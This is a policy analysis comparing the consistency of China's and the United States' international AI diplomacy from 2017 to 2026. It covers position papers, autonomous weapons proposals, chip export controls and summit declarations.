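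*Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2026) distinguishes ideological polarization, in which parties move apart on policy, from affective polarization, in which their supporters come to dislike each other. Over the past three decades, ideological polarization has grown in the US Congress and affective polarization has grown among the American public. Voters who mainly want their own side's policy care less about the proper way to enter or leave an agreement, and a divided Congress finds it harder to restrain a president.

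Review of Democracy's *When Democracies Start to Self-Destruct* reports Myrick's finding that politicians in extremely polarized countries also try to mobilize their base instead of appealing to the median voter. This weakens the first of Leeds and Mattes's two mechanisms. Two presidents who mobilize opposite halves of the country can each win half the vote and share almost no supporters, so a large coalition no longer guarantees continuity.

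Myrick compared trends in polarization and foreign policy across countries, using new measures of how far parties disagree about foreign affairs. Those comparisons are descriptive, so she studied the United States more closely to see how polarization might produce the effects she describes. Before the 2024 presidential election, she asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary crises with a foreign adversary. Half imagined that Kamala Harris was president and half that Trump was. Respondents, especially strong partisans, tended to approve of a policy from their own party's president and disapprove of the same policy from the other party's. The experiment did not ask about broken agreements, but voters who judge a policy by who adopts it seem unlikely to punish their own president for leaving an agreement.

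Her main case is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. In theory, a hostile Congress can help a president negotiate, because he can tell the other side that legislators will reject anything weaker. But the Republican presidential primary gave members of Congress a reason to attack the talks themselves. Senator Tom Cotton wrote an open letter telling Iran's leaders that a later Republican president could easily reverse the deal. The White House had hoped that moderate Republicans would support an agreement, but Obama concluded it without them, and Trump later withdrew. Because Iran had been publicly warned that this might happen, the withdrawal was more unreliable than unpredictable.

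Because Congress is divided and a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, US presidents increasingly use executive agreements or non-binding political commitments instead. Such commitments, including any on AI, are easier to make but less dependable for partners, because a successor can drop them much as Trump revoked Biden's AI order.

Trump's first term gives some support to both sides. He complained constantly about NATO but stayed in it, and Congress stopped him from lifting sanctions on Russia. Mattes sees the greatest change in trade policy, as one would expect from her research with Leeds. Biden then kept much of Trump's trade policy, which she attributes partly to the two men competing for the same blue-collar voters. Trump left the Paris climate agreement and the Iran deal, neither of which had gone through the Senate as a treaty. But he also left the Open Skies Treaty, a Senate-approved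 agreement that allowed members to make observation flights over one another's territory. Senate approval therefore makes a commitment harder to abandon but does not guarantee that it will last.

American foreign policy is still less polarized than that of many other democracies. Myrick names South Korea, Taiwan and Israel as places where foreign policy is more central to party conflict. She also finds substantial agreement between Republicans and Democrats on sanctions, national defence and investment in technological competitiveness. In AI diplomacy, a partner can expect both parties to want American AI to stay ahead, but that shared aim could make either party reluctant to accept limits on the technology.

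If Myrick is right, the United States is losing an advantage without China gaining one. A polarized democracy with weaker constraints becomes more like the nondemocracies in Leeds and Mattes's data, which were usually less steady than democracies after a change of leader.

### Applying the results to China

Since 1949 China has had six paramount leaders: Mao Zedong, Hua Guofeng, Deng Xiaoping, Jiang Zemin, Hu Jintao and Xi. Whether any of the five handovers changed the supporting coalition depends on the definition of "coalition". If it means the Communist Party as a whole, none of them did, and the statistical studies suggest considerable continuity when another party official replaces Xi. If it means the narrower faction around the leader, a successor from a rival faction would bring a new coalition to power. Nondemocracies are most likely to change their foreign policies after such a handover.

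The more personal Xi's rule is, the more likely the second possibility becomes. Both of Leeds and Mattes's mechanisms would then make change more likely, because Xi and his successor would share few essential supporters and the successor would face little domestic constraint. Officials might still slow him down, as Duterte's did. A successor from one of the groups within Xi's own faction would be harder to classify, since he would share some of Xi's supporters and might need to push others aside.

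Smith found that new autocratic leaders have tended to move their countries back towards neutral positions. China often votes against the United States at the UN, so a successor who moved towards neutrality would make Chinese policy less consistent, but he might also be easier for Washington to negotiate with. This tendency is an average across many autocracies, including military governments and monarchies that have little in common with China's party-state, so it is a weak basis for predicting what one leader would do.

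The studies give limited support to the claim that stable leadership has made China a more consistent partner since 2012. A new leader can bring a change of coalition, which is one source of foreign policy change, and China has not had a new leader in that time. But a sitting leader can also change policy because he changes his mind, responds to a shock or discovers that an old policy has failed. Germany's chancellor Olaf Scholz had been in office for less than three months when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and he then changed policy twice with the same coalition. He first agreed to send weapons to Ukraine, which Germany had not done before, and promised to raise defence spending to 2% of national income. By September 2023, Mattes notes, his government had retreated from its commitment to meet that target every year.

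A study of handovers can miss this kind of volatility, or even make an autocracy look steady because of it. Suppose an autocrat reverses his foreign policy three times in twelve years and his successor reverses it once more. The study compares years with a change of coalition to years without one, so the three earlier reversals count toward the baseline. They make the handover look less disruptive, although the country's partners have had to cope with four reversals.

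To test the claim about Xi, researchers would need to compare governments while the same leader stays in power. Eleonora Mattiacci's book *Volatile States in International Politics* covers a related problem, governments that swing between cooperation and conflict. Researchers could use UN votes for one such test because they can measure them every year under the same leader, but the votes would reveal little about promises that are hard to keep. A study of leadership handovers would miss the swings in Xi's AI policy that Singer and Sheehan describe.

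## China's official AI positions compared from 2017 to 2026

China issued all its main statements on international AI policy under Xi, so comparing them is a useful test of whether policy stays stable when the leader doesn't change. The comparison can test only whether China's positions are consistent, not whether China is reliable. The AGILE Index can't replace it because countries score higher on governance for having rules.

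### From a domestic plan to a diplomatic programme

In July 2017 the State Council published a domestic plan for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina translated it into English as *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). In foreign policy, the State Council wanted China to promote the creation of international AI organizations, help write technical standards, and spread AI through the countries of the Belt and Road, its overseas infrastructure programme.

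China submitted papers on autonomous weapons to UN talks in Geneva in 2016 and April 2018. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers military AI as a whole. The government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) applies similar principles to AI in general.

The later texts are broader and more ambitious. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contains Xi's proposed principles for governing AI worldwide. China sponsored the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), a resolution on helping developing countries acquire AI skills and infrastructure. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) has 13 points, from data centres to safety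 testing. The most recent text is Xi's July speech in Shanghai, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

China's call for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI has barely changed since the State Council made it in 2017, a year before Xi used the phrase in a speech. The exception is the UN resolution, which uses "safe, secure and trustworthy", wording from an earlier resolution led by the United States.

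### Eight items in six texts

The table starts in 2021 because the 2017 plan was a domestic programme and the 2018 paper dealt only with weapons. Each entry compares a text with the one before it. A dash means the item is still missing from the text's recommendations.

| Item | Military paper, 2021 | Ethics paper, 2022 | Initiative, 2023 | UN resolution, 2024 | Action plan, 2025 | Xi's speech, 2026 |
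|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the UN | – | – | added | reworded | reworded | reworded |
| Sovereignty, by name | present | dropped | added | dropped | added | dropped |
| Equal access for developing countries | present | reworded | reworded | kept | kept | kept, with figures |
| Opposition to technology controls | present | reworded | reworded | reworded | reworded | reworded |
| Human control | present, for weapons | reworded, for all AI | kept | dropped | added, as "controllability" | reworded |
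| Loss of control, by name | – | – | – | – | – | added |
| Open-source AI | – | – | added | reworded | reworded | reworded |
| Binding international rules | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Only equal access and opposition to technology controls appear in all six texts. China came closest to asking for binding rules when it called for a "universal international regime" on military AI in 2021 and an "international agreement" on ethics in 2022, but it did not say either should have legal force. Outside the weapons talks, China has consistently preferred voluntary frameworks.

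Some of the gaps reflect a text's subject or audience more than a change in China's position. The UN resolution leaves out human control partly because it excludes military AI, and its wording had to suit a very large number of governments. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support* reports that it had more than 140 sponsors. The phrase "human rights" occurs several times in the resolution but nowhere in the 2023 initiative, the 2025 plan or the 2026 speech, so it was probably a concession China made to win broad support. On technology controls, the resolution contains only a mild request for a "non-discriminatory business environment". But while thanking Washington for its help with the resolution, China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a US Treasury proposal to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

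The initiative, the action plan and the speech make a fairer comparison because each sets out China's view of AI governance as a whole. In the 2023 initiative, the foreign ministry used the word "oppose" four times, including once against "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for sanctions and export controls. The ministry did not use the word in the 2025 plan, instead asking countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". Xi used it again in 2026, urging governments to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept", a complaint China had already made in 2021. China's demand for fewer technology restrictions therefore stayed the same from 2021 to 2026, although its tone softened in 2025 and hardened again in 2026.

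Military AI disappeared from China's general AI texts over the same period. In one sentence of the 2023 initiative, China asked all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in using AI for military purposes. Neither the 2025 plan nor the 2026 speech mentions the subject. China kept discussing it in the weapons talks, so the omission doesn't show that Beijing had abandoned its position, but a government that read only the general texts would no longer have learned what that position was.

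### Constant words, changing commitments

China has used "sovereignty" to mean several things in its AI positions. In 2021 it opposed using superior AI to undermine another country's sovereignty and territory, which is a military concern. By 2023 the threats it named were disinformation and interference in a country's "social systems and social order", and it said companies supplying AI abroad should obey local law. A government could cite the 2023 wording to block a foreign chatbot because of its political answers. The 2025 plan lists sovereignty as one of several principles. Xi did not use the word in 2026, though he warned that AI should not undermine "the uniqueness of cultures".

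The promise to help developing countries is steadier, but who is expected to provide the help has changed. In 2021 China said that developed countries should help poorer ones strengthen their governance of AI, which left China itself under no clear obligation. The 2025 plan assigns the task to "leading countries in AI". In 2026 Xi pledged that over five years China itself would provide 5,000 training places, build AI application centres with six regional groupings such as the African Union, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

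These commitments are the easiest in the series to check, because a partner can count trainees and working weather systems in 2031, which is not possible for a principle like "inclusiveness". They are also modest. If 130 countries shared the training places equally, each would get about eight a year. The shift from broad principles to countable commitments makes China's position more useful, although under a strict test of consistency it counts as a change.

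China's broad wording on open-source AI, meaning technology that others may freely download, use and alter, leaves Beijing plenty of room to change what it releases. The 2023 initiative calls without qualification for making AI technologies available "under open-source terms". The UN resolution mentions risks as well as benefits. The ministry's 2025 plan discusses shared platforms, documentation and safety guidelines for open-source communities at length, but it calls for the open flow only of "non-sensitive technology resources". If China later decided that its best models were sensitive and stopped releasing them, it could say that its position had not changed. Companies and governments that had built their services on those models would still lose access to new versions.

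Xi's brief mention of open source in his 2026 speech is weak evidence that China is retreating from it. Chinese ministries issued an action plan the same day with measures in eight areas, including open source, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Translation adds to the vagueness because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), a bilingual edition of the Shanghai speech, translates it as "secure" in one passage about keeping AI controllable, "safe" in another, and "security" where Xi objects to other countries' reasons for restricting technology. One government might fear that an AI system will escape its operators, and another might fear that it will help dissidents. Both could endorse a call for *anquan* and then adopt quite different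 policies.

### Growing attention to extreme risks

Near the end of the speech, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Neither the 2023 initiative nor the 2025 plan addresses the risk so directly. The change matters for AI diplomacy because loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is one of the few dangers that would threaten every country no matter who caused it.

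China's official concern about extreme AI risks dates back to at least 2017, when the State Council wanted China to study "robot alienation", which seems to mean machines turning away from human purposes. China's 2018 weapons paper refers to "breakaway from human control", and its 2022 ethics paper advises governments to "bear in mind worst-case scenarios" and develop early warning. The general statements of 2023 and 2025 are less pointed. They cover testing, levels of risk and misuse by terrorists, and the 2025 statement adds emergency response. Attention to extreme risks has therefore grown, but with interruptions.

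Responsibility for human control has also shifted. In 2021 China wanted people to be able to suspend a weapon at any time, which an engineer could at least try to test. The 2022 paper makes governments responsible for requiring developers to keep all AI under human control, while the 2023 initiative makes developers directly responsible for that control. In 2026 Xi said that "we" should ensure it, without naming a type of model, a danger threshold or anyone who would decide that control was weakening.

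Xiaomeng Lu observes that Chinese officials have become more proactive on safety as their models near the frontier, which would explain the timing. If she is right, advances in the technology caused the change, and it could last as long as they continue. But the evidence for the change is a few lines in a speech whose first theme was innovation and growth. An American negotiator could reasonably use those lines to open a discussion of losing control of AI, though they would be a poor basis for assuming that China had accepted any limit on its own laboratories.

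### From the UN to an organization in Shanghai

In 2023 China said it would "support discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution" for AI. The 2024 resolution gave the UN a "central and coordinating role" in development cooperation, a narrower field. The 2025 plan called the UN "the main channel" and supported two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance. In 2026 Xi announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) had "come into being in Shanghai". China's position on the UN was now that countries should "recognize" its "important role".

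China's emphasis on the UN declined slightly less than the English version of Xi's speech suggests. In the Chinese text, he asked countries to put the UN's important role into practice, which is stronger than asking them to recognize it. But he still dropped the phrase "main channel" and spent more of the speech on WAICO than on the UN.

A defender could say that China kept the same aim and changed only how it pursued it, which the earlier texts did not rule out. The State Council called for international AI organizations in 2017, and in 2023 China promised to support discussions at the UN without agreeing to wait for their result. China can also work through both bodies.

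The route still matters to other governments, because almost every country already belongs to the UN, while a new organization needs members and has its headquarters in its sponsor's largest city. A diplomat who had read the 2023 initiative closely might have expected China to seek a new institution, but at the UN in New York or Geneva. The 2025 action plan, which was supposed to set out China's programme, does not mention WAICO, although China proposed the organization in the same month. Anyone following Chinese statements more widely had a year's notice before the founding.

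### The autonomous weapons that China would ban

China's position on autonomous weapons shows how a government can keep the same wording for years without giving up much. On 13 April 2018, its delegation in Geneva called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, through a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition that wants a ban, welcomed China as one of four additions to a list that now had 26 countries.

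The delegation stressed that it wanted to ban only the *use* of such weapons, which would leave countries free to develop them. Kania (2018) points out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that on the same day the Chinese air force released details of a competition to test autonomous drone swarms.

The paper that China had presented a few days earlier narrowed the ban much further, because it gave these weapons five characteristics:

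1. They are lethal.
2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while they carry out a task.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
4. They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. They learn from their surroundings and expand their abilities beyond what people expected.

Kania noted that a ban on weapons of this kind could be symbolic while legitimizing nearly everything else. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) made clear that a weapon must meet every criterion to be banned, since it proposed prohibiting systems with "all of the five characteristics".

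China's proposed ban would not cover some weapons that many people would call killer robots. For example, a drone might search an area for enemy soldiers and attack them without human approval. Although it would be lethal and choose its own targets, the ban would not apply if the drone could tell targets apart by their uniforms, its software did not evolve in flight, and its operator could call it back by radio.

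The ban is narrow. A lethal weapon may have or lack each of the other four characteristics, which makes 16 combinations, and China would prohibit only one. If the ban covered any lethal, fully autonomous weapon with at least one of the remaining three characteristics, it would prohibit seven. The combinations are not equally likely in practice, and the one China chose is among the least attractive to any army, because commanders have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that may attack their own troops. Kania notes that China's military puts special weight on centralized control, so it would have had reason to avoid such weapons even without a treaty.

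In the 2022 paper, China classed most other autonomous weapons as "acceptable". They may be highly autonomous as long as they remain under human control, people can suspend them at any time, and they comply with the laws of war. China wanted each country to choose its own measures for meeting these conditions, so "human control" could mean that an officer approves every strike or that an officer only monitors the weapon and can stop it. Chinese delegates could keep endorsing "human control" while their army moved from one practice to the other.

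The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) finds that China's definition continued to require all five characteristics through the 2025 talks. China's support for a binding treaty was less steady. It backed a legally binding protocol in a 2016 paper, left that out of its April 2018 paper, and within days called for a protocol. In 2022 it wrote that countries "could consider" a legal instrument. By 2024 it wanted one only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after governments had agreed on definitions and scope.

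That condition has some merit, because negotiators can hardly ban a weapon they cannot define. It also allows China to support a treaty in principle while delaying it for as long as others reject China's definition. Kania suggested that China may also have backed a ban to put pressure on democratic governments whose voters care more about the issue. These explanations are compatible, and the texts do not show which mattered most in Beijing.

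China was still more forthcoming than some other military powers. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel had all rejected a ban by April 2018. In November 2025, 156 countries backed a General Assembly resolution urging progress towards a binding instrument. China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against it. Abstaining is reasonably consistent with the phrase "when conditions are ripe", but it shows much less support than the "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol that China expressed in 2018.

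A year later the weapons convention held a review conference in Geneva, where any member could block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal force open. China has therefore not yet had to decide whether it would accept binding rules on weapons its own army might want.

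## How far democracies' AI positions moved with elections

Under Xi, China often changed the wording and emphasis of its AI positions but seldom reversed one. The United States reversed several of its own positions after Trump succeeded Biden in January 2025, but kept others through every change of president. It has also changed direction twice on chip sales to China since Trump returned, with no presidential election in between.

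### Trump's break with Biden, and with his own first term

Trump revoked Biden's main AI safety order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain* (2025). Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and find whatever conflicted with the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or cancel it. A foreign ministry working with an American agency on AI safety could not have known that winter which projects would survive. Some did, but Kevin Werbach of the Wharton School, writing for Perry World House, says that American safety work narrowed to cybersecurity and alignment, the problem of making AI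 systems do what their developers intend.

The diplomatic break came in stages. In February 2025 the United States declined to sign the non-binding statement of the Paris AI summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Trump's science adviser recalled that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried in Paris to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity". The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July. The Washington think tank CSIS notes in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* that the administration used the plan to accuse many international efforts of favouring "burdensome regulations" and to make countering Chinese influence in international bodies a task for the government.

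At the UN that September, Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, Axios (2025) reported. He also called fear of existential risk an "ideological fixation", according to CSIS. The U.S. government told the UN's disarmament committee that trying to control AI through global bodies was "counterproductive".

In 2025 Trump sharply reversed his own first-term policy as well as Biden's, both of which had supported international cooperation on AI. CSIS notes that Trump's first administration endorsed two sets of international AI principles in 2019, those of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, and those of the G20. In 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Biden went further with the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, a UN resolution and a Council of Europe treaty. The end of Biden's order was foreseeable from the Republican platform,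 but nothing in Trump's first-term record suggested the change at the UN.

The table makes the same kind of comparison for the United States as the one above for China. A dash means the issue was barely on the diplomatic agenda.

| Issue | Trump, 2017–2021 | Biden, 2021–2025 | Trump, 2025 | Trump, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary AI principles | endorsed | endorsed | refused in Paris | signed in New Delhi |
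| AI governance at the UN | – | led a resolution | rejected | rejected |
| Extreme risks from AI | – | signed the Bletchley Declaration | dismissed | agreed to talks with China |
| Staying ahead of China | an aim | an aim | an aim | an aim |
| Chip sales to China | first limits, on certain companies | restricted | restricted further, then relaxed | relaxed, then restricted |

In another apparent reversal, the United States joined China, Russia, Iran and the European Union in signing a non-binding declaration in New Delhi, a year after refusing to sign the one in Paris. The signature is better evidence that the text had become acceptable to Washington than that Washington had returned to Biden's policy. MeriTalk lists "secure and trusted AI" among the declaration's seven pillars, but in New Delhi Kratsios welcomed the summits' move away from safety and repeated that the administration would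 "totally reject global governance of AI".

### What survived the change of president

The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology. In its last week in office, Biden's White House (2025) said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Trump's officials speak of exporting the American AI "stack", meaning the chips, data centres and models together. Werbach quotes one official as wanting to maximize the use of American models on American hardware "all over the world".

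Biden and Trump both wanted India to buy American technology, but they disagreed about how to achieve that. Biden's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 limited chip exports to most of the world and gave close allies easier access. Trump's Commerce Department dropped it in May, two days before companies had to comply. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the department said that Biden had demoted dozens of countries to "second-tier status". India was one of them, according to Kratsios. An Indian official planning a data centre would have faced one set of rules in January and another in May.

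Policy towards China changed much less. On the day it dropped the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models. Before 2018, American firms could sell China a wide range of semiconductor products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. No president has returned to that policy since. Under Biden, the bureau said its 2022 and 2023 controls were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make those critical for military advantage. Trump's officials still defend their own controls on security grounds. This consistency is Beijing's main complaint about American policy.

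### Chip decisions within one presidency

The two presidents shared an aim, but the rules kept changing. The table lists the main decisions on AI chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market.

| Date | President | Decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Biden | Bars sales of the most powerful chips | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Biden | Extends the controls to more chips | Tighter |
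| January 2025 | Biden | Issues the Diffusion Rule | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Trump | Halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip made for China | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Trump | Drops the Diffusion Rule but adds warnings about Chinese AI | Mixed |
| July 2025 | Trump | Lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump | Permits sales of the stronger H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Trump | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries | Tighter |

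US policy on selling AI chips to China changed without a change of president. Trump first restricted sales, as Biden had, then reversed that decision three months later, in July. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, before the reversal. Hine's article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs adds that the reversal was part of a trade deal in which China eased its limits on exports of rare earths, the metals that many electronic products need. Linking chip controls to trade gave Beijing evidence that it could bargain over restrictions that Washington had justified on security grounds.

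The government then announced a 15% fee on the resumed sales, and in December Trump offered access to the H200 chip in return for 25%, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials had until then presumed they would refuse licences for such chips, but under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), they would judge each application separately. A seller had to show that American customers would not face shortages, that the Chinese buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent US laboratory had tested the product.

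The looser policy had little practical effect. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Yet Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that there had been only "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, blamed a "paucity of orders" from China, which wanted to develop its own chips.

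US policy changed again on 16 November 2026. Chinese companies had been getting round the sales ban by renting American chips in data centres abroad. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, explains that a supplier now needs a licence for any data centre that serves Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of a standard measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 H200 chips, at about 15,800 units each. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless they are headquartered in the United States and report every month. The same rule formally abolished Biden's Diffusion Rule. Trump's officials had condemned Biden for ranking countries, but their own rule also singles out countries, though fewer of them.

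Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the new rule appeared on the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi. The evidence suggests that the election did not cause the rule, although it came 13 days after Democrats won control of Congress. The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had described the plan more than two months before the summit, and the House had already passed a Republican's bill with the same purpose.

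A scandal and a fight between departments explain the timing better. Huang had resigned the week before over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows Chinese technology, reports in *Recursive Self-Denial* that the Commerce Department had stalled for months on putting Megaspeed on a trade blacklist, despite pressure from Bessent. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule that Commerce issued. Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. A president who stays in office still depends on rival agencies, as Xi does.

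American chip policy changed direction twice in 19 months, which is too few changes to estimate a rate but enough to make it hard to defend the usual view that American policy is fixed for four years and then open to revision. Chips may be an extreme case, because some companies gain or lose billions from each decision and lobby accordingly. The changes also mostly showed inconsistency rather than unreliability, since Washington had promised China little about chips outside the rare-earths deal. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that China could still buy the H200 under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). By then Nvidia had chosen to stop selling AI chips to China, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), so government permission did not guarantee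 supply.

The next change in US policy is hard to predict. Rhodium Group estimated how much more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. If Trump bargains over access, the American lead peaks at 7 times in 2027 and falls to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. If he and Congress enforce strict controls, the lead reaches 12 times in 2027 and is between 5 and 17 times in 2030, depending mostly on how many chips China can make. Rhodium expects a muddled policy between the two as advisers gain and lose influence. Even under one president, a Malaysian company deciding whether to build a data centre for Chinese customers has to plan for all of these outcomes.

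### Talks with Beijing but no global rules

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to a Super Intelligence Dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In Shenzhen two months after the agreement, Trump again opposed global regulation that might stifle AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's risks (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

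These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Trump's officials had objected to international bodies with authority over American companies, and a dialogue between two governments creates no such body. In June, State Department official Jacob Helberg had called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with other countries on particular threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026).

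The Trump administration changed its mind about the dangers of AI. In September 2025, Kratsios treated concern about extreme AI risk as an ideological obsession. By November 2026, after AI had become far more capable, Trump was saying the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management.

### Europe, Britain and South Korea

A February 2026 vote suggests that AI diplomacy is mostly stable in democracies other than the United States, even though they change leaders too. The United States objected to the UN's new scientific panel on AI and demanded a recorded vote on its 40 members. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Newsday noted that American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia. But 72 of the UN's 193 members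 cast no vote, and voting to appoint scientists does not show that a country is ready to accept limits.

The European Union is the main contrast because it legislated. The European Commission, its executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 under Ursula von der Leyen. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Parliament and the member governments approved it in the spring of 2024, shortly before elections that moved the Parliament to the right. The new Parliament did not repeal it, and von der Leyen won a second term.

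Europe retreated later, while Ursula von der Leyen still led the Commission. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk requirements from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It said that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. European companies and the Trump administration had also complained about the burden. China's policy has likewise swung between control and growth without a change of leader.

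EU policy changed differently from American policy, however. Trump had needed only a signature to change policy, but von der Leyen had to publish her proposal months before the deadline and win over both the Parliament and the member governments. Her proposal also left the bans in force. A company that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 could fairly call the Union inconsistent, but it could also follow the public debate and lobby for a different result.

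Britain and South Korea are closer to a direct test, since rival parties took power in both. Britain's Conservative government hosted the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and founded an institute to test advanced models. Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute, but changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". Like the United States, the Labour government refused to sign the Paris statement, but its ministers wanted more detail on how global governance would work and more on national security, which was nearly the opposite of Washington's objection. Britain supported the UN panel a year later.

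In South Korea, the conservative president Yoon Suk Yeol co-hosted the next AI summit in May 2024. He lost office after declaring martial law, and his opponent Lee Jae-myung won the election of June 2025. Three months later Lee chaired the Security Council debate at which Kratsios rejected global governance, and called for international cooperation on AI. South Korea's AI law, passed before Lee took office, came into force under him in January 2026. Lee's party held a majority in the assembly that passed the law, so its survival is less surprising than the continuity in diplomacy. Myrick counts South Korea among the countries where parties fight over foreign policy more than they do in the United States, which makes the continuity more striking.

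Two countries are too few to establish a general rule, and both had less at stake than the United States. Neither is home to the leading AI companies, so they would lose less from international oversight. American policy may have moved further because more money and military power depend on it, and because presidents made so much of it by executive order.

Even so, the claim that stable leadership makes China a more consistent partner rests on a contrast with the United States, mainly over international institutions, and does not extend to democracies in general. Britain and South Korea changed their leaders and largely kept their AI diplomacy, while the United States changed its chip policy twice under one president. Turnover is therefore a poor explanation for American inconsistency. The steadiness of other democracies is of limited help to a government that wants an agreement binding the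 most advanced laboratories, because most of those laboratories are American, the rest are largely Chinese, and neither the European Union nor South Korea can sign for the United States or China.

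## What China agreed to in AI talks and what followed

China has only a short record of AI agreements with other governments by which to judge whether it keeps its word. Since 2023 it has signed most of the general declarations on AI but turned down most of those on military AI. It also agreed to hold AI talks with Washington in 2023 and again in 2026. Almost none of these commitments is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether China has broken it.

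### Signatures and refusals

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023 with the United States and 26 other countries. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, call this an early sign that Beijing was willing to discuss AI safety. The signatories agreed to identify the risks of the most advanced models and to build a shared scientific understanding of them. China did some of that work through Yi Zeng, who represented it on the advisory panel of the scientific report that the summit commissioned. But the declaration doesn't limit what any laboratory may build, so China gave up very little by signing.

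The table shows how both governments responded to the main international texts and votes on AI since 2023. None of these texts or votes legally requires a government to restrict its AI.

| Date | Text or vote | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action on military AI, The Hague | joined | joined |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | signed | signed |
| November 2023 | Political declaration on military AI | declined | wrote it |
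| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | co-sponsored | wrote it |
| May 2024 | Ministers' statement, Seoul AI summit | declined | signed |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity-building | wrote it | supported |
| September 2024 | Blueprint on military AI, Seoul | declined | endorsed |
| February 2025 | Paris AI summit statement | signed | declined |
| February 2026 | Declaration on military AI, A Coruña | declined | declined |
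| February 2026 | Members of the UN scientific panel | voted for | voted against |
| February 2026 | New Delhi AI summit declaration | signed | signed |

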